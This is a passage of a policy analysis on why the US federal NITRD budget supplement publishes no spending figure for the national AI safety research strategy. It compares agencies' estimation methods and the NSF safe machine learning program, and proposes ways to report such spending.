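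Agencies may not have produced the estimates. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) examined this order, a second executive order on AI and the AI in Government Act. The researchers could publicly verify that the government had met some of the requirements, but less than 40 percent of them, and found that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not provided plans identifying their regulatory authority over AI. Their summary does not mention the spending estimates, and any estimates sent only to the White House would have been hard for outsiders to verify.

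The duty probably still applies, because it recurs every year and the order sets no end date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the order for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The report lists a duty to "prioritize AI research and development" among the requirements in force in July 2025, which matches the section of the order that contains the estimates. GAO also recorded that President Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but did not report that this order had been rescinded.

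### Does the law explain the missing figure?

On its website, NITRD says that the 1991 Act requires the supplement and that the supplement is organized by program area. The legal requirement may well have made this format routine. NITRD must produce figures by program area every year, while a breakdown by strategy would be extra work that neither Act clearly requires.

But NITRD already reports more than the law requires. The High-Performance Computing Act does not require a table for the AI crosscut, but the supplement includes one. The National Science and Technology Council explains that the table provides "a more complete view" of federal AI research. NITRD could add a table of AI spending by strategy on the same basis.

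The two Acts and the executive order do not forbid such a table, though agencies would still have to leave out classified programs, as they do now. The law therefore lets agencies omit the figure, but the White House and the agencies decide whether to do so.

### Possible changes to the law

In June 2026, the U.S. Code still required the director to establish program areas. The Code contains only laws that Congress has passed, so it would not show a pending bill to require agencies to report spending by strategy. It also would not include appropriations committees' reports on spending bills, which can ask agencies for specific information.

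Congress could solve the reporting problem with a small amendment to the National AI Initiative Act that requires the "disaggregation of spending" to follow the priorities in the strategic plan. The President could partly solve it without Congress by ordering agencies to publish their estimates under Executive Order 13859.

An amendment to the AI Act might not last long, because the President's duty to carry out the National AI Initiative ends in January 2031, according to GAO. If the reporting duty ends with it, the main law on reporting AI research spending to Congress will be the High-Performance Computing Act, which requires totals by agency and program area.

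## Whether agencies could report spending by strategy

The law allows the White House and the agencies to publish an amount for each strategy, so they probably do not for practical or institutional reasons. Four explanations are plausible: the strategies overlap, agencies' accounts do not record spending by strategy, compiling the figures would cost too much, and no office has an interest in the result. NITRD's other tables are a good test of all four, because if NITRD publishes similar figures despite the same difficulty, that difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

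### Strategies overlap

An official could defend the omission by arguing that spending totals by strategy would mislead Congress. Many AI projects serve several strategies, so a total for each of the nine would either count some money twice or depend on arbitrary choices.

The premises are right, but the conclusion does not follow. Counting money twice causes trouble only if readers add the figures together, and NITRD already publishes tables that repeat money from other tables. The AI crosscut is one of them. Another is NITRD's table for advanced wireless research, which gives the part of the communication networks budget that pays for this work, in millions of dollars:

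| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All communication networks | 877.0 | 1,224.0 | 572.2 |
| Advanced wireless research | 363.3 | 741.8 | 173.6 |
| Remainder | 513.7 | 482.2 | 398.6 |

Spending on communication networks rose by $347 million between FY2024 and FY2025. The extra row shows that spending on wireless research rose by more than that, while the rest fell. A safety row under the AI program area could show the same kind of shift.

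Wireless research is an easier case than safety because all of it belongs to one program area. The National AI Research Institutes are a closer match to safety. In the FY2025 supplement, NITRD gave them their own table, showing $118.5 million for FY2023, $69.0 million for FY2024 and a request of $72.3 million for FY2025. The Education Department's research arm provided $4.4 million of the FY2024 amount, but it reported all its computing research that year under education and workforce, not AI. The table therefore combined money from at least two program areas, as a safety total would have to. The FY2026 supplement replaces the table with a link to NSF's website.

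Overlap among the nine strategies is a good reason not to publish a total for each, since readers might expect the totals to add up, but it is a weak reason not to publish a single total for safety.

### Agencies' accounts do not record strategies

Another argument against reporting spending by strategy is that the figures would be inaccurate. Agencies presumably keep their accounts by appropriation, program and award, without a code for strategies. To report safety spending, officials would have to estimate how much of each program's budget counts as safety research. Those estimates would be little better than guesses, which do not belong in an official budget report.

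However, the AI crosscut seems to consist largely of such estimates. NSF's round percentages suggest this, and the figures from NIH, which funds medical research, suggest it more strongly. The next table shows what percentage of NIH's spending in each program area the agency counted as AI. The first three columns of figures come from the FY2026 supplement. The last shows the enacted amounts for FY2024 from the previous supplement.

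| Program area | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2024 in the previous supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication networks | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 36.7 |
| Human interaction | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 35.5 |
| Networked physical systems | 33.5 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 39.5 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 19.7 |
| Education and workforce | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Electronics | 60.9 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 32.0 |
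| High-capability computing research | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 33.2 |
| Computing infrastructure | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| Robotics | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 30.7 |
| Data management | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 30.5 |
| Software quality | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 26.9 |

The percentages differ across the three years by no more than rounding would produce. But the FY2026 budget request is 39 percent below the FY2025 estimate for data management and 47 percent below it for human interaction. If NIH had counted AI projects separately for each year, cuts this deep would almost certainly have changed the AI share somewhere.

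NIH most likely multiplied each area's budget by a fixed ratio, though the supplement does not describe its method. NIH may have calculated the ratios from an actual count of projects in one year and then applied them to the other two. The previous supplement has the same pattern with different percentages. For example, AI's share of the data management budget was 30.5 percent in FY2023, FY2024 and FY2025.

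A new count would help explain why the percentages differ between the supplements. In high-capability computing research, the AI share for FY2024 almost doubled, mostly because the area's total fell from $150.7 million to $83.0 million. The AI amount rose only from $50.0 million to $53.9 million. NIH probably moved non-AI projects out of the area.

The estimates NITRD accepts have a large effect on the reported totals. NIH and NSF together account for 75 percent of the FY2024 crosscut. The higher ratio for NIH's data management alone added more to that year's AI total than NIST, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and NASA together spent on core AI.

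The wireless figures are also less exact than they look. NITRD put wireless research for FY2024 at $369.5 million in one supplement and $363.3 million in the next, a difference of less than 2 percent. The total stayed stable only because larger changes at different agencies mostly canceled out. The Navy's share fell from $33.9 million to $5.7 million, while the share of NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, rose from $0.2 million to $24.8 million.

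So NITRD cannot consistently reject a safety figure for being an estimate. The argument still has some force, because fixed ratios would work badly for safety. Suppose NIH decided that 2 percent of its AI research was about safety and used the same percentage every year. Its safety figure would rise and fall with its AI budget, and would not show whether NIH was giving safety a higher priority. A small share is also harder to estimate. An error of one percentage point matters little when the true share is 40 percent, but it can double a share of 1 percent or halve a share of 2 percent. Agencies would need to look at actual projects, at least every few years.

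Agencies already know the amount for some programs. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, requested $58.0 million for AI in FY2025, up from $28.0 million enacted for FY2024. NITRD attributes the entire $30.0 million increase to computing infrastructure for red teaming advanced AI systems, including for dangers to critical infrastructure. Red teaming is part of Strategy 4. The increase was proposed rather than actually spent, but no one had to estimate what share of it was for safety.

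### The work would cost too much

Even if agencies could produce good estimates, they might have better uses for their time. Federal AI research consists of thousands of grants, contracts and internal projects, and someone who understands the research would have to read at least a short description of each. Few people would use the result. If the estimates would take more work than they are worth, NITRD is right not to ask for them.

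Agencies have already sorted their AI programs under the nine strategies, in the appendix to the FY2025 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024). Adding a budget to each of the 17 entries for Strategy 4 would take far less time than starting from scratch.

The list would need checking before it could be used to report spending. It describes an Air Force project on positioning, navigation and timing as a trust framework for an autonomous Apache helicopter, in words that also appear in the entry for an Army program. This looks like a copying error. The NIH entry is a committee that advises the agency's director on emerging biotechnologies, and the NASA entry is about protecting aviation from attacks such as false GPS signals. Neither description mentions AI. If NITRD had attached budgets to these entries, the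 total would have included money that had little to do with AI safety.

The largest programs would take the most work. NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program has more than 1,000 active grants, and only some concern the security of AI. Assuming ten minutes per grant, one person could review 1,000 grants in 167 hours, or about four weeks. That is not much for a program of this size, and most grants last several years, so later reviews would be shorter. Reviewing grants at all agencies would take much longer, but agencies could leave out small programs or examine a random sample of grants.

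Recent changes to the supplement lend some support to the cost explanation. The FY2025 edition divided large departments' AI figures among their offices and explained changes of more than $10 million agency by agency. The FY2026 edition does neither and omits the appendix of programs. Its compilers may have had less time or fewer staff, although it came out much later than usual.

But NITRD kept the wireless table, which requires separate amounts from up to ten agencies and offices, so it evidently still produces an extra breakdown when someone considers the subject important enough. The work involved may explain why there is no full table of nine strategies, but it does not explain why wireless research has its own figure and AI safety does not.

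### No office has a stake in the figure

The last explanation is that officials have little to gain from producing a figure for each strategy. Congress gives money to agencies, not to strategies. No official can move money from Strategy 5 to Strategy 4, and no one has to answer for a strategy's total. A published figure could also cause embarrassment, since critics might call it too low or ask why it had fallen.

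The point about who controls the money fits what is known about the AI working group. The group reports AI investments and, according to NITRD, is "guided by the nine strategic priorities" of the 2023 plan, so it would be a natural choice to report spending by strategy. But its job is to coordinate agencies, and it has no safety budget to defend or explain.

The claim that officials publish extra figures only when the news is good is conjecture, and the FY2026 supplement counts against it. NITRD kept the wireless table in that supplement even though it shows a proposed cut of 77 percent from the FY2025 estimate.

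There is better evidence that officials like to draw attention to increases. In the FY2025 supplement, NITRD introduced the wireless request as an increase of 33.4 percent, measured against the previous year's request. The increase was only 6.7 percent over what Congress had enacted for FY2024. This example shows how NITRD presents its figures, but it doesn't explain why NITRD collects them.

The lack of a single budget holder cannot be decisive either, because wireless research also lacks one. Its money goes to the Defense Department, NSF, NIST and several others. But it has a stable category and support from successive administrations, and NITRD kept the table for it even as the reasons given for the research changed. In the FY2025 supplement, NITRD linked the research to bridging the digital divide. A year and a half later, NITRD linked it to American leadership in 6G, the next generation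 of mobile networks, and cited a presidential memorandum on the subject.

AI safety has never had a budget category, although it has kept the same title in three strategic plans. Of the four explanations, the one that seems most convincing to me is that no one with enough influence has asked for the figure. A stronger version, that officials are avoiding embarrassment, would need evidence from inside the agencies.

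### The cybersecurity roadmap

Federal cybersecurity research has its own strategic plan, and a 2014 law requires the government to publish a roadmap for carrying it out. The roadmap does not give spending amounts either, which suggests that the missing figure is not unique to AI safety.

The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Implementation Roadmap* (2024) lists agencies' main programs and marks each with an X under one or more of 12 priorities. The Council notes that the list is not exhaustive and that the programs "vary substantially in their sizes and amounts of funding." An X can therefore represent very different amounts, and the roadmap does not show which programs are large. The Council's *FY2019 Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Implementation Roadmap* (2018) already listed projects under the 2016 cybersecurity plan.

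The FY2025 cybersecurity roadmap does not show what each priority costs, even though the law requires the roadmap and cybersecurity has its own working group, plan and program area. This makes it less likely that anyone singled out AI safety when leaving out spending figures. NITRD normally seems to give amounts for program areas and only descriptions for priorities, though the tables for wireless research and the AI Institutes are exceptions.

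The roadmap also shows why the choice of list would matter. One priority, "Realize Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", covers AI that is verifiably safe, secure and resilient, which is close to Strategy 4. The roadmap marks four programs under this priority and no other: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, NIH's Bridge2AI, the Army's TrojAI, and a university research program listed as Cyber Defense MURI. None of the four is among the 17 entries for Strategy 4 in the other appendix to the same supplement.

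The two appendices disagree in the other direction too. The National Science and Technology Council lists NIST's Secure Software Development Framework under Strategy 4, while the roadmap marks it for resilient design and supply-chain security but not for secure AI. Bridge2AI produces datasets for AI research, so its place under Strategy 5 in the Council's appendix makes sense. Adding up the program budgets on each list would give two different totals for what sounds like the same priority. Before asking agencies for amounts, NITRD would have to choose one definition and apply it to every program area.

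### Three ways to report it

NITRD could publish a safety figure in at least three forms, each based on something it has already done:

| Form | What it would count | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety sub-category of the AI program area | Safety research in core AI | Safety research in the other 11 areas | One extra amount a year from each of 18 agencies |
| Safety crosscut table | Safety research in all 12 areas | Classified research and agencies with no row in the tables | About 70 amounts a year, and reviews of large programs |
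| Amount field in the program repository | Budgets of listed programs | Most research by government scientists, and programs not on the list | Regular updates to more than 220 entries |

**The sub-category** would take the least work. NITRD would write a short definition, as it has for advanced wireless research, and the 18 agencies and parts of agencies with money in the AI area for FY2026 would each report one more number. Many could report zero. The safety amount would be part of the AI amount, so readers would not mistake it for additional money.

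The weakness of a sub-category is that agencies report similar work in different areas. Homeland Security appears to put its research on AI security mostly under cybersecurity and privacy, so its safety figure would be too low. If the department began reporting a $10 million AI security program under AI instead of cybersecurity, federal safety spending would appear to rise by $10 million even though the research had not changed. A sub-category would still be much better than nothing, provided that NITRD labeled it as safety research within core AI and not as total safety spending.

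**The crosscut table** would fix this problem by having agencies report the safety part of their work in every program area, as they already do for AI. In the FY2026 request, agencies reported AI money in about 70 combinations of agency and program area, including the 18 in the AI area. The safety table would need an amount for each, though again many would be zero. It should also have room for amounts from areas where an agency reports no AI spending, because NASA's research on verifying autonomous systems may be in one of them.

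Agencies might fill the table using fixed ratios. NITRD could reduce this risk by asking only for actual spending. For example, NSF cannot list its grants when it submits a budget request, but two years later it has a list that someone can read. A table covering one year instead of three would also need only a third as many numbers.

Agencies could also report two amounts, one for projects whose main purpose is safety and one that adds projects with a substantial safety component. These would roughly match the narrow and broad definitions of safety research. Unlike a single figure, the two amounts would let readers see how much of the total depends on judgment.

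**The amount field** would give readers the most freedom, because they could choose which programs to count instead of accepting an agency's choice. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) shows what the entries might look like. It lists yearly amounts for individual institutes funded by the Department of Agriculture and links to NSF's public award records for most of the others.

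Amounts for individual programs can be misleading too. One agricultural institute received $8.0 million in FY2023, was due to receive nothing in FY2024, and had a request of $4.0 million for FY2025. Its researchers presumably kept working through FY2024, since agencies often pay for several years at once. The field would therefore need to show how long each payment was meant to last.

A search for Strategy 4 would also return some programs that do not belong in a safety total. For example, the institute that develops AI agents to defend computer networks does not meet the narrow definition of safety, and IBM pays for part of it. Without a second field giving the share of each program's budget spent on safety, readers would have to count the program's whole budget or none of it.

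The repository would also be the hardest to maintain, since NITRD seems to have stopped updating it even though it has no budgets to update. A table in the annual supplement is more likely to last, because NITRD has to produce the supplement anyway.

The crosscut table would therefore be the best choice. NITRD could start with actual spending by only the Defense Department, DARPA, the Energy Department, NIH, NSF, NIST and Homeland Security. The first five accounted for 81 percent of core AI spending in FY2024. NIST and Homeland Security add less than 3 percentage points, but NIST houses the government's main center for testing AI models, and Homeland Security reports research on AI security. Leaving them out would save little work and could omit a good deal of safety research.

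## What the missing figure hides

Because NITRD publishes no figure for the safety strategy, outsiders cannot tell how much agencies spend on it, what share of AI research it gets, or whether the amount is growing. They also cannot tell how agencies divide the money between preventing accidents and stopping attackers, or whether spending changed after each new plan. Officials, researchers and private funders make claims and decisions that depend on all of this information.

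### The amount

People who want Congress to spend more on something usually start with what it spends now. SCSP (2024) did this for AI research as a whole, comparing federal spending of roughly $3 billion a year with the $32 billion target that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had set three years earlier. Nobody can make a similar comparison for safety research, so a member of Congress who wants to add $10 million for it cannot find out whether that would double the budget or barely change it.

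A partial remedy is to add together the budgets of programs that publish them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) program on safe machine learning is a good candidate. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gives a planned budget of $20 million, half for FY2023 and half for FY2024. This matches the maximum value of the planned grants. At each of two deadlines, NSF expected to make up to five awards of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a total of up to $10 million.

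The first round funded 11 projects instead of the planned nine, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. In one, Princeton researchers are building a monitor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. In another, a Harvard team is looking for mathematical assurances that generative AI will behave as intended.

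Some of the money was private. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total. If there was no other private money and the second round went ahead as planned, the federal part was $15 million, or about 1.4 percent of NSF's core AI spending in those two years. A stricter count includes only the $10.9 million that NSF announced for the first round. All of the private grant might have gone into that round, so the federal part could be as low as $5.9 million. NSF described the whole $10.9 million as its own investment.

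A count like this gives only a lower bound on spending, because programs without a published budget, such as Homeland Security's research on AI security and NIST's testing center, would count as zero. A low total would therefore not show that the government spent little.

A count based on this program would also misrepresent changes over time. NSF planned only two rounds and has since archived the call for proposals, so the count would drop to zero in FY2025, even though the researchers had up to four years to finish their projects.

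No outside organization seems to have published an estimate of federal spending on AI safety research. The existing outside counts cover AI in general. Of these, *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, probably uses the most careful method. It covers 235,692 competitive grants from 45 federal agencies, with start dates from 2017 to May 2023, drawn from a commercial research database. The database's software assigns each grant to a field, and the study counts those in "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing" as AI. It identifies 19,459 such grants and sorts them by agency and type of recipient.

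Someone could train similar software to pick out safety research from grant summaries. It would still miss contracts and research by government scientists, and Schoeberl and Dohmen warn that agencies differ a lot in how they report grants. The results might also disagree with the official figures. Schoeberl and Dohmen counted more than four times as many AI grants at NSF as at NIH, whereas NITRD's tables for FY2024 show NIH as the larger funder of AI research. This may partly be because they counted grants rather than dollars, but the two sources also define AI differently.

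Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts contracts instead, and reports that the Defense Department had 1,319 AI contracts in 2026, up from 657 two years earlier. Agencies use contracts to buy AI products as well as research, so this count is an even poorer measure of spending on safety.

### The share of AI research

When NSF announced the first grants for safe machine learning, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that the agency considered safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI". Testing that claim requires knowing what share of AI money goes to safety. The 1.4 percent from the bottom-up count is not enough, because it is a minimum for one agency and the true share could be many times higher.

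The share also depends on the AI total, which may itself be misleading, as an earlier NITRD total was. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a review of NITRD by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, found that much of the $4.3 billion NITRD then reported paid for computers, databases and other infrastructure used by researchers in other sciences, rather than for computing research.

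The best evidence came from NIH, which PCAST chose because its records were unusually open. Analysts looked at the 100 largest awards that NIH had reported as computing research, which were worth nearly $600 million, about half of the agency's total. Experts judged that only 2 to 11 percent of this money, roughly $12 million to $66 million, paid for research on computing. Most of the rest supported biomedical research, through resources such as the Protein Data Bank, a shared collection of protein structures. Other agencies did not report enough detail for anyone to repeat the analysis, but PCAST thought many of them probably had the same problem.

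The council believed the error had done harm, because policymakers who thought they were already spending $4 billion on computing research saw less reason to spend more. David Shaw, who co-chaired the working group behind the review, said in PCAST's press release, "We're investing less than we think, and less than we need." The council asked NITRD's coordination office and OMB to separate infrastructure for other fields from computing research in the budget categories.

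Three years later, PCAST (2013) reported progress in several research areas, including cybersecurity and large-scale data. The budget categories still do not make the separation that PCAST asked for. The National Science and Technology Council's FY2026 supplement lists a request of $1,429.8 million for computing infrastructure and applications, but its tables do not show which sciences use the equipment.

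The finding is 16 years old and predates the AI total, so it does not prove that the total is inflated. But NIH accounts for almost a third of the AI total, and more than half of its crosscut comes from data management. If safety research received $100 million in FY2024 (an invented figure), that would be 2.6 percent of the published AI total. If a third of the total turned out to be infrastructure for medicine and other fields, excluding it would raise the share to 3.8 percent, even though agencies spent the same amount on safety.

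### The trend

The published figures are consistent with claiming either that the President's FY2026 budget would have cut AI safety research or that it would have protected the most important work. From the FY2025 estimate to the FY2026 request, core AI falls by 22 percent, the AI crosscut by 46 percent, and the total by 33 percent.

Safety spending does not necessarily follow total AI spending. For it to stay level, its share of the total would have had to rise by about half, for example from 2 to 3 percent.

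In the request, some parts of the AI budget grow, some hold steady and others fall faster than the total. The next table compares parts of the AI budget that probably include safety research with the AI total, in millions of dollars:

| Part of the AI budget | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's AI work in cybersecurity and privacy | 23.4 | 31.0 | +32% |
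| All AI work at NIST, Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration | 182.6 | 180.0 | −1% |
| AI total, all agencies | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 | −33% |
| All agencies' AI work in cybersecurity and privacy | 199.9 | 65.6 | −67% |

If most safety research was at the three agencies in the second row, which test AI models or work on their security, the FY2026 request would have barely changed its funding. If most of it was security research that agencies reported under cybersecurity and privacy, its funding would have fallen about twice as fast as the total. About half of the decrease in cybersecurity and privacy comes from the health research agency ARPA-H, which reported $65.9 million in that category for FY2025 and requested nothing for FY2026. Without ARPA-H, the decrease is still 51 percent.

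The National Science and Technology Council gives two reasons for the lower request, which affects every program area except electronics. One is that agencies are looking for savings. The other is that spending in priority areas tends to exceed the request, because agencies receive and fund more good proposals than they planned for. If the second reason is right, some of the decrease comes from comparing a request with an estimate and would disappear in the final figures. The FY2025 estimate also includes supplemental funds. Without them, core AI funding falls by 19 percent instead of 22.

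Congress did not accept the proposed cuts. In January 2026, President Trump signed a law that funds many of the science agencies. Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, reported small increases for NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science. The administration had proposed cutting NSF by more than half, but the agency received $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. That is about 3 percent below the $9.06 billion that Physics Today gives for the previous year. The Office of Science's computing research program received a larger increase of 7.7 percent.

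The bills for health and defense came later. The University of Washington's *Final FY26 Appropriations Bills Released* (2026) lists $48.7 billion for NIH, an increase of $415 million, and $145.9 billion for the Defense Department's research, development and testing.

These decisions probably reversed most of the proposed decrease in AI research. NSF and NIH account for 65 percent of that decrease, and Congress kept both near their FY2025 budgets. The supplement came out in May 2026, months after Congress had made these decisions, but gave only the request for FY2026. The National Science and Technology Council warns in a footnote that the figures may differ from final spending. A reader who missed the footnote could have reported a one-third cut in federal AI research that Congress had largely rejected.

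The appropriations do not show what happened to safety research either. Congress generally funds NSF through six large accounts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* explains, and gives some directions for particular programs in the statements that accompany the bills. One of these directions, according to AERA's *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies*, is that no NSF research directorate should lose more than 5 percent compared with FY2024. A directorate could obey this limit and still stop funding AI safety, since a program of $10 million a year is a small part of its budget.

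### Accidents and attackers

Private funders need to know how the government divides safety money between accident prevention and security. Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. A funder with that aim would want to pay for what the government neglects, and might make different grants if most federal safety money already went to accident prevention.

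NSF's call for proposals shows that an agency can separate research on attacks from research on other failures. It states that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". The program covers failures without an attacker, including systems that report unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations and systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. All of its money therefore counts as spending on preventing accidents or keeping systems under control. There is no comparable figure for security, because the Homeland Security and NSF figures that include it also include the use of AI to defend other computers.

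The government's move from "safety" to "security and resilience" makes the division even harder to follow. The table shows an invented agency that spends $10 million a year, first under the old heading and then under the new one, in millions of dollars:

| | Old heading | New heading, same research | New heading, different research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Protecting AI from attackers | 4 | 4 | 10 |
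| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, the agency has changed only its vocabulary. Someone searching its budget for "safety" would find nothing and might wrongly report that the work had ended. In the last column, the agency has stopped all its research on accidents, but the total is the same and the new heading describes the remaining work accurately. Readers could not tell the two cases apart from a published total for "security and resilience".

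NSF's program could continue under the new heading, at least on paper. In its call for proposals, NSF already asked for "resilience to 'unknown unknowns'", meaning dangers that the designers did not foresee, and for ways to inspect a model's internal logic. An official could describe both in the new vocabulary without changing any project. The call is now in NSF's archive, but this doesn't show that the new vocabulary ended the program, because NSF had planned only two rounds from the beginning.

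### Whether money followed the plans

The White House will presumably publish another strategic plan, and people who want it to include AI safety assume that the plan would affect what agencies fund. The National Science and Technology Council made a similar assumption in its 2024 progress report, which describes agencies' work as "a comprehensive response to the 2023 Strategic Plan update". Testing this assumption would require figures for safety spending before and after a plan, measured in the same way.

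Even the AI totals are not good enough for such a test. There was no AI total before the FY2020 request, so nobody can compare spending before and after the 2016 plan. The 2019 plan came out only three months before the first figures. Totals exist from before and after the 2023 plan, but agencies changed how they counted AI spending for FY2024, just when an effect might have begun to appear.

NSF posted the call for its safe machine learning program on February 27, 2023, almost three months before the third plan came out, and had already set the amounts for both years. The program cannot have been a response to that plan, although the progress report counts it as progress under Strategy 4. The 2019 plan, or drafts of the third that circulated inside the government, may have influenced it.

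Even a figure for spending on the safety strategy could not prove that a plan caused an increase. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the third plan, and public concern about AI grew quickly. If safety spending rose in FY2024, agencies may have been responding to the same events as the people who wrote the plan. But the figure would be strong evidence that a plan had little effect if it showed that spending did not rise afterward.

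### Objections to a single figure

Some people who know federal research well may think a single safety figure would do more harm than good, partly because much safety work is part of other research. An engineer who designs a more reliable robot may spend a tenth of her time on safety without separating it from the rest, and a figure limited to projects labeled as safety would leave out that time. Such a figure might also encourage agencies to treat safety as a specialty when they ought to build it into everything.

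This is a good argument against presenting one figure as the whole of federal safety work, but it does not rule out a figure for projects whose main purpose is safety. The National Science Foundation has already written usable rules for identifying such projects. Its call for proposals excluded projects that did not focus on safety and projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy. Reviewers had to apply these rules to the applications they received. An agency could use the same rules to choose projects for a narrow figure and include work like the engineer's in a broader one.

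If the White House asked for more safety research, agencies might also relabel existing projects, which would raise the figure without any new work. The Pentagon's budget documents suggest that some offices began describing old projects as AI once AI became a priority.

The best protection against relabeling is to publish the programs behind the figure along with their budgets. The 2010 review found a large overstatement at NIH because experts could examine individual awards, and just 100 awards covered half the money. Relabeling can also make the figure too low, since officials who think "safety" has become an unwelcome word may describe the same research as reliability or security. A fixed definition and a list of programs that outsiders can check would make both kinds of relabeling easier to notice.

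The last objection is that spending does not measure results. The National Nuclear Security Administration's proposed $30 million increase for testing advanced AI was three times the yearly budget of NSF's program on safe machine learning, but it would not necessarily have improved safety three times as much. The increase was for computing infrastructure, while a good mathematical idea from an $800,000 grant might be useful for decades. Officials could also satisfy critics by raising the figure with expensive projects that achieve little.

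All of this is equally true of the amounts NITRD already publishes for robotics, wireless networks and AI itself. Congress uses those amounts to see what the government is paying for and looks elsewhere for evidence of whether the research worked. For safety, the progress reports describe some results, such as DARPA's runway warning system. Without the cost, Congress cannot judge whether results like these were worth the money or whether the same money would have achieved more in another program.
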